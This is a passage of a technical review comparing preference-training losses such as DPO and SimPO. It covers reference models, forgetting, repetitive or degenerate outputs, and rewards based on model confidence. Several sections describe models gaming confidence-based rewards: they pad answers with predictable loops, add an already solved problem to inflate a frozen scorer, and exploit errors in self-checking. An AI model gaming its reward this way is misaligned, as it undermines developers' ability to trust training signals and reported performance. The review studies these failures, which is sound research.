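Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found that the training code had ignored the seed when ordering the data, which made most repeated runs identical. After Li fixed this, two DPO runs on the same 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K.

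### The nearest published comparison

The SimPO paper comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference model, in an appendix that adds length normalization to DPO. This table combines those results with the results of an earlier experiment that removed SimPO's constant margin. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 score followed by the Arena-Hard score.

| Loss | Reference model | Constant margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
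|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | no | yes | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | no | no | 16.8 / 11.7 | 30.9 / 20.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | yes | no | 21.0 / 15.2 | 21.7 / 15.6 |

SimPO with γ = 0 differs from length-normalized DPO only in lacking the reference, so it is a better comparison than full SimPO. By that comparison, keeping the reference raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and lowered it by 9.2 points on Mistral-Instruct. Arena-Hard scores moved in the same directions.

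This doesn't fit the idea that staying close to a weak reference model hurts. Only Mistral-Base benefited from the reference, and it was the weaker starting model, scoring 8.4% on AlpacaEval 2 against 17.1% for Mistral-Instruct. The preference pairs also differed, since other models generated the answers for Mistral-Base, while Mistral-Instruct generated its own. The loss functions may also have needed different values of β and different learning rates.

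In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary DPO with SimPO on newer models and found a different pattern. On public pairs, SimPO led by 2.6 points with Llama-3.2-3B and 9.9 with Qwen2.5-7B. On pairs that the instruction-tuned versions of those models had written themselves, DPO led by 2.5 and 0.5 points respectively. They suggest that length normalization helps less on self-written pairs because the two responses in each pair are closer in length. That doesn't explain SimPO's large lead over length-normalized DPO on Mistral-Instruct, where the pairs were also self-written.

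All of these are chat scores, so we can't tell from them whether the reference model protects math or knowledge. The closest evidence on math is the Tülu 2 experiment by Lu and colleagues. The model trained with a loss close to length-normalized DPO kept its GSM8K score and the one trained with SimPO did not, but the margin and the number of training passes also differed.

### Equal settings can be unfair

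In a controlled comparison on math, Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on pairs built from GSM8K's training problems, using the same optimizer and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ for every loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SimPO averaged 38.2% on GSM8K over five runs, against 49.8% for DPO. SimPO came last of 20 preference losses and was the only one with a statistically significant difference from DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

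However, Li set β to 0.1 for both methods, which leaves SimPO with almost no restraint, as in the runs by Lu and colleagues that collapsed.

The other results don't suggest that the missing reference is the cause either. Four of the 20 losses leave out the reference model. ORPO came first, with 53.9%, and CPO sixth, with 51.4%, while SimPO and its variant AlphaPO took the last two places. Of the four, only ORPO and CPO have an SFT term, which resembles the pattern in the SimPO paper's GSM8K scores.

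With the 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO moved from last to first, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. Li trained this model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Li attributes the reversal to the model's size, because LoRA made no difference to SimPO's score on the 3-billion-parameter model. But that scoring requires an exact answer format. Under more lenient scoring, DPO led by 4.0 points on the larger model.

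Lenient scoring also changes the result for the 3-billion-parameter model. The starting model scored 62.9%, and training lowered this to 44.3% with SFT, 42.9% with DPO and 40.6% with SimPO. DPO, which keeps the reference model, scored about two points higher than SimPO, while all three kinds of training lowered the score by around 20 points.

### Do the three conditions hold up?

Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's low divergence to a small learning rate, diverse preference data and the robustness of large language models.

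The learning rate is the best-supported explanation, based on their own Llama 3 runs. But high rates also do damage under other losses. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a large drop in helpfulness at a higher learning rate in an experiment with plain SFT. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was only slightly higher than at the lower rate, so a KL penalty might not have prevented the drop.

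An SFT term, which ORPO includes, isn't enough to protect a model from too high a learning rate either. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that ORPO's recommended learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶ was too high for math training and significantly lowered the model's performance.

The evidence that diverse data prevents the loss is weaker. Every Llama 3 run in the SimPO paper's learning-rate experiment used the same broad set of prompts, and this didn't prevent the loss at the highest rate. Li trained only on math problems, yet SimPO lowered the average on three tests of science questions and common sense by just 0.3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Those tests are multiple-choice, so they could miss damage to free writing.

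*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a similarly small drop across six general benchmarks after preference training meant to update a model's factual knowledge. The paper attributes part of this stability to the general preference pairs that made up half of the training data, but it doesn't measure their effect separately.

Robustness is hard to use as a condition because a developer can't know in advance whether a model is robust. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, Gemma 2 was robust and Llama 3 was not, although they are similar in size.

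### Would a reference model have protected Llama 3?

DPO's anchor reduces a pair's weight in the gradient only after the model favors the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does, so it does not limit the first steps. Later, when these weights fall across most pairs, Adam partly offsets the fall by rescaling the updates. There is therefore little reason to expect this kind of anchor to make a high learning rate safe.

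The most direct evidence comes from a repeat of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment with better-labeled pairs. DPO's GSM8K score fell by 14.2 points, about as far as SimPO's, which fell by 13.0. DPO also gained less in chat, reaching 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 against SimPO's 53.7%. Meng and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method, from four values between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶, so the two may have trained at different rates. Still, using a reference model did not prevent a large drop in DPO's GSM8K score.

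Lowering the learning rate looks like a better remedy than adding an SFT term. SimPO with an SFT term reached 41.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 4.6 points on GSM8K when the prompt included five worked examples. SimPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ reached 44.6% and lost 1.5 points on GSM8K without examples in the prompt. The comparison is rough because the GSM8K prompts differed.

Several papers nevertheless credit the reference model with preventing forgetting. *CapTrack* (2026) found an average capability loss of about 2.5% after DPO and up to 12.7% after instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT. It suggests that DPO's implicit constraint toward the reference is the likely reason. But the listed learning rate for fine-tuning was five times that for DPO (1 × 10⁻⁶ versus 2 × 10⁻⁷), and the comparison included no reference-free method. Singh and colleagues likewise attribute SimNPO's loss of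 utility to its lack of a term limiting distance from the original model, but on the dataset where SimNPO did worst, its learning rate was more than twice NPO's.

Some of the claims rely on earlier ones. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that removing the reference model markedly reduces robustness, and they cite Pan and colleagues among their sources. Pan and colleagues cite the SimPO paper, which lists the three conditions but doesn't test whether DPO needs them.

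Ahrabian et al. and Pan et al. both searched over learning rates for DPO and SimPO, but neither group measured math or knowledge. In Pan et al.'s search, SimPO's best rate was always at least as high as DPO's. For the two instruction-tuned models, the best rate was 1 × 10⁻⁶ with SimPO, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ with DPO. A developer who tunes only for chat may therefore train SimPO at a higher rate than DPO and mistake the effect of the rate for the effect of removing the reference model.

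The best evidence that a reference model helps comes from Dokmeci and colleagues, who trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four sets of math pairs. Each set used a different method of generating solutions and contained about 1,100 to 1,600 pairs. The table gives GSM8K accuracy at the best of five passes through the data, followed by the average over all five. The starting model scored 76.1%.

| How the solutions were generated | DPO | SimPO |
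|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 77.6 / 76.8 | 80.7 / 78.9 |
| Prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning | 77.6 / 74.5 | 77.6 / 53.0 |
| Tree search over partial solutions | 77.8 / 77.3 | 78.0 / 59.7 |
| Several distinct approaches, each worked out | 81.2 / 79.3 | 83.2 / 81.5 |

SimPO was better than DPO on two of the datasets and unstable on the other two. With the step-by-step data, it averaged only about 47% over the four passes other than its best. With the tree-search data, DPO's average on the harder MATH problems also fell, from a starting score of 48.2% to 42.8%, but SimPO's fell further, to 24.2%.

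Dokmeci and colleagues found that the incorrect step-by-step solutions often contained repetition and poor reasoning, and they suspect that these rejected responses hindered learning. SimPO may be especially sensitive to them. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have a high average log-probability. SimPO would then give those pairs extra weight from the first training step, but DPO would not. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from those of SimPO's length normalization and constant margin, so the natural next test would be to run length-normalized DPO on the same pairs.

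## When do outputs become long, repetitive or meaningless?

Preference training can also leave a model that fails to stop, repeats a phrase or writes nonsense. In an early example from the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested a simple baseline called unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, without a reference model. They left it out of their summarization and dialogue experiments because its output was generally meaningless. When they gave the trained model a forum post about a relationship to summarize, it wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over.

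One proposed cause of these outputs is that training can lower the rejected response's probability without limit. If the terms for the chosen and rejected responses have equal weight, the unlikelihood loss is the negative of the gap between their log-probabilities, so widening the gap from 100 to 200 nats lowers the loss by 100. With DPO at β = 0.1, the gradient from a pair shrinks toward zero long before the gap is that wide.

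*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) cites the DPO paper for the claim that removing the reference model can cause degeneration. But the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper also lacks the weight that shrinks DPO's updates on a preference pair as the model learns it, and Rafailov and colleagues identify that weight as the important part. SimPO and CPO have no reference model but do have a weight that shrinks in this way. The baseline is therefore evidence about losses without such a weight, and it doesn't show what happens when only the reference model is removed.

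### Weakening the anchor step by step

Liu and colleagues' own experiments are more informative. They trained two SFT models with 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and the other Tulu 2, using DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, with each model as its own reference. They lowered β in steps, which weakens the anchor to the reference, and measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

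| β | Mistral, win rate | Mistral, ranking accuracy | Tulu 2, win rate | Tulu 2, ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Lowering β, which weakens the constraint toward the reference model, improved both the Mistral model and Tulu 2 at first. At β = 0.005, however, the Mistral model scored about four points below its peak, and Tulu 2's output degenerated. DPO also failed at this value in Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment. The output of a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, degenerated only at β = 0.001, so the threshold varies between models.

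Ranking accuracy rose at every step and reached 68% in the model whose output had degenerated, so it couldn't be used to detect the failure. For every run, Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs, but this didn't prevent the failure. A developer would have had to read or score the model's own text to notice it.

### The token that ends an answer

Liu and colleagues compared each token's log-probability in the Mistral model before and after DPO training. DPO lowered token probabilities in general, but a small set of tokens changed far more than the rest, and a smaller β made this set larger. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which a model generates to finish its answer, had the largest drop in log-probability. The drop grew as β got smaller, and the answers generally got longer.

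A moderate fall in the log-odds of stopping can make answers much longer. If a model stops at the end of each paragraph with probability 0.9, it writes an average of 0.11 extra paragraphs after the first. Lowering the log-odds by 3 nats reduces the probability to 0.31 and raises the average to 2.2. Lowering them by 10 nats raises the average to about 2,400, so in practice the model writes until it reaches the length limit. Much of what it writes after completing its answer may be repetition.

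Liu and colleagues see this as a weakness of the reference constraint itself. DPO applies the constraint to the response as a whole, so one token can become thousands of times less likely while most of the others barely change.

### Removing the anchor

They then removed the reference model from the loss without otherwise changing its form, which leaves the CPO loss without its SFT term. They also tested a version with an unusual reference, the probability the SFT model gives the response without seeing the prompt. The table gives the best result for each loss, all starting from the Mistral model.

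| Reward based on | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Mean length, tokens | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205.0 | |
| log-ratio to the SFT model (DPO) | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359.4 | 0.01 |
| log-probability alone | 12.84 | 69.7% | 744.5 | 100 |
| log-ratio to the SFT model without the prompt | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389.3 | 0.01 |

The model trained without a reference model wrote answers twice as long as the DPO model's. Its answers won less often, although it ranked held-out pairs more accurately. The longer answers were still meaningful. When asked for a recipe for canjeero, a Somali flatbread, the model gave a usable method but added two lists of toppings, a note on other kinds of flour and a closing paragraph of encouragement. The DPO model gave a shorter recipe but wrongly said that the bread is known as cannoli.

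Both models became less likely to produce the end-of-sequence token. The DPO model kept a larger difference between the token's log-probability at the end of chosen responses and at the end of rejected ones. The model trained on log-probability alone generally gave the token more extreme probabilities but distinguished less between good and bad places to stop. Liu and colleagues conclude that the reference model helps stabilize this behavior.

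The best β for the loss without a reference was 100, ten thousand times DPO's. At that value, the weight on a pair drops to 0.1 once the chosen response leads by about 0.02 nats, so training has little further effect on a pair once it is in the right order. Liu and colleagues offer another explanation. They prove that this loss corresponds to maximizing reward plus β times the entropy of the model's output, and they suspect that the extra entropy helps prevent degeneration.

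That derivation implies that dropping the reference model should make answers more varied, but loss of variety is a common complaint about preference training in general. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes models that converge on a narrow set of high-reward responses. It attributes this to current preference methods as a group, so it is weak evidence against dropping the reference model.

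Whether ORPO outscores DPO on AlpacaEval 2 depends on the β used for DPO. In a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7, which is higher than the 13.42 of an earlier DPO model trained at β = 0.1 but lower than the 16.25 that DPO reached at β = 0.01.

Liu and colleagues also kept a reference model but replaced it with a stronger one. When the Mistral model used a better Mistral model as its reference, its win rate rose to 20.25. With that same reference, Tulu 2, which descends from Llama 2, never beat its starting score. Its output also degenerated at β = 0.1, a value that had caused no degeneration when Tulu 2 served as its own reference. So keeping a reference model did not prevent degeneration here. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the reference, Tulu 2 reached 11.17. They suggest that the reference must resemble the model being trained.

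### Why averaging matters more without a reference

Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 200, and the starting model gives both an average log-probability of −0.8 per token. Their totals are −240 and −160, so the chosen response starts 80 nats lower only because it is longer. A loss on raw totals keeps this initial gap. DPO removes it by subtracting the reference model's totals, which contain the same gap, and SimPO removes it by dividing by length.

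To make the two responses equal in that loss by changing only the chosen one, training has to raise the chosen response's average log-probability from −0.80 to −0.53. A model can do this for many pairs at once by making long text more predictable, and repeated text is very predictable. Meng and colleagues warn that this overcompensation increases the risk of degeneration.

The test with the prompt-free reference fits this explanation. That reference has no information about which answers suit the prompt, but it gives longer responses a lower total probability. Subtracting it kept the mean length at 389 tokens, close to DPO's 359. Most of the reference's effect on length therefore came from a simple length correction, which a developer can make without a second model.

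Meng and colleagues tested the effect of removing length normalization from SimPO. They report that the outputs then contained long and repetitive patterns. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for Mistral-Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% for Mistral-Instruct, a larger drop than when they removed the target margin. The 11.9% for Mistral-Base is close to the 12.84 that Liu and colleagues obtained with a similar loss and starting model.

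The next table gives mean answer lengths on AlpacaEval 2, which counts characters. (The figures from Liu and colleagues are in tokens, so the two sets aren't comparable.)

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |
| SimPO without length normalization | 2,345 | 2,067 | | |
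| CPO | 1,827 | 3,245 | 2,495 | 2,166 |
| SLiC-HF | 1,525 | 2,088 | 1,540 | 1,977 |

Removing normalization made Mistral-Base's answers 26% longer. It made Mistral-Instruct's answers slightly shorter on AlpacaEval 2 but 26% longer on Arena-Hard. Mistral-Instruct's win rate still fell by 13 points, so excess length can't be the whole problem. Meng and colleagues report answer lengths but no count of repeated phrases, so it's hard to tell how much of the loss came from repetition.

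The SimPO paper also reports the rank correlation between the length of held-out responses and their average log-probability. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is similar to the starting model's. Even after training, the model without normalization gave the rejected response a higher reward in training pairs where the chosen response was shorter, so it had largely learned to prefer longer responses. DPO's reference model only partly corrects for length, because training can still exploit a length bias in the data.

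These correlations don't predict how long a model's answers will be. DPO has a higher correlation than SimPO, but SimPO's answers were 13% to 26% longer than DPO's on three of the four starting models and 3% shorter on the fourth, Llama-3-Instruct.

CPO uses total log-probabilities without a reference model, and even with its SFT term, its answers on Mistral-Instruct reached 3,245 characters, nearly twice the starting length. Correcting for length lowered its win rate from 28.8% to 23.8%. CPO scored higher than SimPO with this model on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, and Meng and colleagues suspect that the benchmark favors long answers.

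SLiC-HF also combines total log-probabilities with an SFT term, but its answers were shorter than CPO's on all four models. This may be because its ranking loss stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses sooner. That loss is zero once the gap exceeds a set margin, and Meng and colleagues searched margins of no more than 2 nats. With the β values they tried for CPO, the weight on a pair drops to 0.1 only when the chosen response leads by 22 to 220 nats, depending on β.

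### Collapse onto a single token

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse or degeneration in SimPO "with proper tuning". The most important setting to tune is the learning rate. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the highest rate in their search, a model trained with SimPO can produce incoherent sentences or completely repetitive responses.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training goes too far. Their main loss ranks responses by average log-probability, with no reference model, margin or SFT term. For two responses, it is the same as SimPO with γ = 0. They applied it to pretrained models with no SFT stage, mostly using 5,383 lists of four responses about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be.

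After training, Llama-2-7B picked the best response in 99.5% of 600 unseen lists, but 96% of the samples it wrote freely were degenerate, nearly always repeating the meaningless token "textt". Fourteen of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested collapsed within six times the normal length of training. They counted a run as collapsed once one token had absorbed most of the probability that other tokens lost, so the 14 include some models that could still write. Llama-3.1-8B met this criterion when only 18% of its samples were degenerate.

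They traced the collapse to the model's final hidden vector, from which it computes every token's score. Training shifted this vector by nearly the same amount at every position in both chosen and rejected responses. The loss hardly reacts to such a shift. Suppose a meaningless token has log-odds of −25, so the model almost never chooses it, and the shift raises its score by 30 nats. The token now has a probability of 0.993 at every position, and the log-probability of every other token has fallen by 5.0 nats. If the chosen and rejected responses had average log-probabilities per token of −0.8 and −1.5, they now have −5.8 and −6.5. The gap is still 0.7, so SimPO's loss is unchanged.

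When Li and colleagues added the learned shift to an untrained model's hidden vectors, the model collapsed in the same way. Random shifts of the same size did not have this effect, which is good evidence that the learned shift causes the collapse.

Adding a reference model to this loss did not prevent the collapse, because it only shifts the gap by a fixed amount. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response didn't prevent it either, which is more surprising because that term penalizes a fall from −0.8 to −5.8.

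Ordinary DPO, however, did not collapse even with three times the normal training. Li and colleagues explain this by how far each loss widens the gap per token before its effect fades. For a 300-token response, DPO at β = 0.1 has nearly stopped widening the gap once it has grown by 0.07 nats per token. SimPO with β = 2 and γ = 1 continues until the gap reaches 1.6 nats per token. DPO at β = 0.005 continues until the gap has grown by about 1.5 nats per token, close to SimPO's figure, and Tulu 2 degenerated at this setting even with its reference model in place.

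Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 collapsed under SimPO when Li and colleagues started from the pretrained models, updated all the weights and trained for three times their normal budget (a little over two passes through the official SimPO data). When they followed the official recipe from a public SFT model, the shift grew but no token came to dominate. Ordinary use of SimPO therefore seems to stay short of collapse, but without a reliable margin of safety, because the same process is already under way.

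Other recent reports are less specific. In *SLIME*, Afanasyev and Iov (2026) argue that losses such as SimPO's can make a model unlearn valid syntax and lose its formatting. Rejected responses are often fluent and partly correct, they reason, and training lowers the probability of the good parts too. They acknowledge that the argument applies equally to DPO. They evaluated their models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which score answer quality but don't measure repetition. *Fine-Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Automatic Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) reports that training with SimPO alone sometimes made a model deviate from the instructions in its prompt, and adds an SFT term to limit this.

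### Repetition with the reference model in place

Meta trained its Llama 3 models using DPO with the reference model and saw the same kinds of failure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes answers that repeated themselves at the end or broke off abruptly. Meta traced both problems to formatting tokens, such as those that open and close a conversational turn. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected response, so the loss pushes the probability of the same token up and down at once. Depending on which effect is stronger, the model may stop too late or too early.

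To fix this, Meta left these tokens out of the DPO loss and added a small SFT term. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which covers another family of language models, adopts both measures and gives the same explanation. The usual DPO loss includes a reference model but neither of these measures, so the reference model alone was not enough to keep these models stable.

DPO can also reduce repetition if the preference pairs target it. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes 7- and 29-billion-parameter models that got stuck in loops on certain requests. The developers paired looping answers with clean ones, and DPO training on about 7,000 such pairs clearly reduced looping in the smaller model. The larger model improved similarly.

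Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with the same approach in *One Byte, One Token*. They had converted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read and write single bytes, and 46% of its answers contained repeated phrases. They used clean answers as the chosen responses and repetitive or endless ones as the rejected responses. Their loss was length-normalized DPO with a reference model, a constant margin of 0.5 and an SFT term, so it had nearly every safeguard discussed so far.

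Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 4,460 preference pairs, which lowered the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%. But the average output grew from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens, even though the rejected response was longer in 99% of pairs. Accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%. In another round, they first trained the model to imitate its own short, correct answers, and accuracy after DPO was 92.7%.

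A third round brought bad samples down to 0.2%, mostly because the model had almost stopped reasoning before it answered. For logic problems, the developers had always used the correct answer with the shortest reasoning as the preferred response, so the pairs also taught the model to skip the reasoning. They later matched the lengths of the two responses more closely so that each pair would differ only in repetition. Very small datasets did not work, and after 28 steps on 218 pairs the model repeated itself more than before.

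## Can a model game the average-likelihood reward?

SimPO's reward for a response is the average log-probability that the model in training gives it, multiplied by β. Text that the model can easily predict therefore gets a high reward, whether or not it is any good.

Suppose a model gives each token of a good answer a probability of 0.45, and each token of a phrase it keeps repeating a probability of 0.95. The average log-probability per token is about −0.80 for the good answer and −0.05 for the repeated phrase. With β = 2, the repeated phrase's reward is about 1.5 higher. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) describes a similar problem in text generation. A program that searches for the most probable continuation tends to produce dull or repetitive text, while people regularly choose less probable words. Researchers sometimes call this problem the likelihood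 trap.

Averaging also gives a repetitive loop a higher reward the longer it continues. Suppose the first pass through a ten-token phrase has a probability of 0.2 per token, and every later pass has 0.95. The average log-probability is −0.36 after 50 tokens and −0.10 after 300. Total log-probability instead favors short answers, because every extra token lowers it.

DPO's implicit reward depends only on how much a response's likelihood has changed from the reference model. If the reference model also assigns each token in the loop a probability of 0.95, the loop's implicit reward is zero, however predictable it is.

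### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Reinforcement learning can show whether this weakness matters, because it searches for high-scoring text. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training raises the probability of the ones with the highest rewards. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested five rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers, including the average log-probability, which is SimPO's reward before scaling. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 math problems and tested it on competition problems.

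| Reward | What it favors | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | responses the model finds predictable | repetition |
| Negative entropy | positions where few next tokens are likely | repetition |
| Probability of the whole response | predictable and short responses | very short answers |
| Self-certainty | next-token distributions far from uniform | slow decline |
| Majority vote | the most common final answer among the samples | slow decline |

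The first two rewards led to repetition because a model can raise both by padding its answer with predictable text. (*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also uses negative entropy as its reward.) Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, as the arithmetic above suggests.

Accuracy rose and then fell with nearly every setting that He and colleagues tried. In the majority-vote runs, the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. Even with their most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

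They explain this as sharpening, in which training amplifies whatever the model already prefers. Suppose the model gives its most common answer to a problem with probability 0.6, and that answer earns a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. With β = 1, the model that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty gives that answer with probability 0.80. If each later round measures the penalty from the previous round's model, the probability rises to 0.92 and then to 0.97. The calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

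A penalty tied permanently to the starting model would hold the probability at 0.80. But the KL penalty that He and colleagues added prevented collapse only when the reward was self-certainty. They argue that such penalties suit fixed rewards and can't stabilize a reward that changes with the model.

The penalty may have been too weak. Its coefficient in the majority-vote runs was 0.005, which in the example would let the odds of the favored answer grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰. Loops also incur only a small KL penalty. A model that always writes the 300-token loop above has a KL divergence of only 31 nats from the starting model, because the starting model also assigns high probability to the loop once it has begun. At β = 0.005, the penalty is 0.15, while the average log-probability improves from −0.80 to 0. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a stronger penalty would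 do.

To see whether training corrected mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, with the average log-probability as the reward. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

Sharpening can still help on other problems. In a further test, the researchers trained a model on six problems where the highest-scoring answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. With the majority-vote reward, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The researchers suggest that a small dataset changes the model only locally.

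### Why the early gains are real

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that a confidence reward could come close to training with correct answers. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for self-certainty, the KL divergence of a uniform distribution from the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the response. Training on 7,500 math problems with this reward raised the model's GSM8K score from 67.3% to 79.2%, compared with 82.6% when it was trained with correct answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the confidence reward raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training with correct math answers lowered it to 8.5%.

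In one version, Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the base model. After about 100 steps, the trained model had learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The run stayed stable when the model in training supplied the scores. A frozen copy of the starting model therefore gives no protection by itself. DPO and RLHF use it to measure how much the model has changed, whereas this version used it to score answers.

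Other versions of the idea failed sooner. Zhao and colleagues report that entropy minimization and a loss that raised self-certainty directly, without comparing sampled answers, both collapsed in their tests.

Models trained with their own method also got worse in later tests. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models, and all three improved early before declining. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, self-certainty increased while accuracy on math problems fell to zero. For the third model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the best checkpoint averaged 34.5% across 12 tests, up from 24.0% and close to the 36.1% from training with correct answers. But finding that checkpoint required correct answers, which the method is supposed to work without.

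Lu, Yang and colleagues also construct a small example in which the rise and fall must happen. A model can begin its answer in three ways, A, B and C, and only B is correct. Its confidence after that first step is lowest for A and highest for C, so their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, plus a shared amount that has no effect. Training multiplies the starting probabilities by 1, $e^{\theta}$ and $e^{2\theta}$, then rescales them. θ grows as training continues.

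| θ | A (wrong, least confident) | B (correct) | C (wrong, most confident) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The model first moves from A toward B, which looks like learning, and then from B toward C. The proof leaves out the KL penalty. If the three rewards stay fixed, adding a penalty toward the starting probabilities would stop training at θ = 1/β. A β of 0.46 would stop it where the model is most accurate, but a β of 0.005 would let θ reach 200. The penalty helps here only if its strength is roughly right, which is hard to judge without correct answers.

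*No Free Lunch* (2025) describes the same pattern more concretely. Training on self-certainty made models use fewer of the transitional words that link steps of reasoning. This helps underconfident models, but with more training a model becomes too sure of its first idea, even when it is wrong. Models that started with low entropy did not improve at all. According to the review *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy minimization helps only if the base model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

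Self-grading doesn't always fail in this way. He and colleagues also trained models on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, and in one run the model used a separate prompt to check its own solutions. Accuracy rose well above the level reached with average log-probability as the reward. The share of correct rewards dropped around step 200, as the model exploited errors in its own checking, but then recovered. Unlike average log-probability, this reward involved checking the solution, which takes only arithmetic in Countdown.

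### What fixed pairs leave untested

SimPO training doesn't generate text, so it can't discover loops the way reinforcement learning does. If a loop appears in no preference pair, the loss neither rewards the model for making it more probable nor measures whether that happens.

The labels also come from a person or a separate judge, so if a looping answer appears in the data, it will usually be the rejected response, and training will lower its probability. The weakness would return if a developer used the model's own average log-probability to label which of two new answers is better.

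Meng and colleagues varied the target margin γ on Mistral-Base and measured reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Reward accuracy kept rising as γ increased, even after the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 had started to fall. Past some point, a larger margin made the model better at ranking existing responses but worse at writing its own.

The weight on each pair may explain this. With β = 2 and γ = 0, the weight falls to 0.1 once the chosen response's typical per-token probability is three times the rejected one's. With γ = 3, it doesn't fall to 0.1 until the ratio reaches 13. Many rejected responses are fluent, so a model may have to distort its probabilities for ordinary text to reach that ratio. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between approximating the true rewards and keeping the model's probabilities well calibrated.

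Reward accuracy measures agreement with labels on pairs the model hasn't seen. The reward was improving by that standard, so this isn't quite reward hacking in the usual sense. But a developer who chose γ by reward accuracy would end up with a worse model, and so would one who relied on ranking accuracy in Liu and colleagues' degenerated runs. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO could in principle lead to reward hacking.

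The best SimPO model shows little sign of gaming the reward. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different models, SimPO training moved Gemma-2-9B-it from 36th place to 25th as of September 2024. Human votes are useful evidence because AI judges can have biases that a model learns to exploit. The comparison included no DPO version of the model, so it doesn't show whether DPO would have done as well.

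### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

If fixed pairs are what protects SimPO, a similar method without them should be less stable. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this by deriving SimPO from a reinforcement learning objective and then training on that objective directly. In place of RLHF's KL penalty, the objective has a bonus for entropy:

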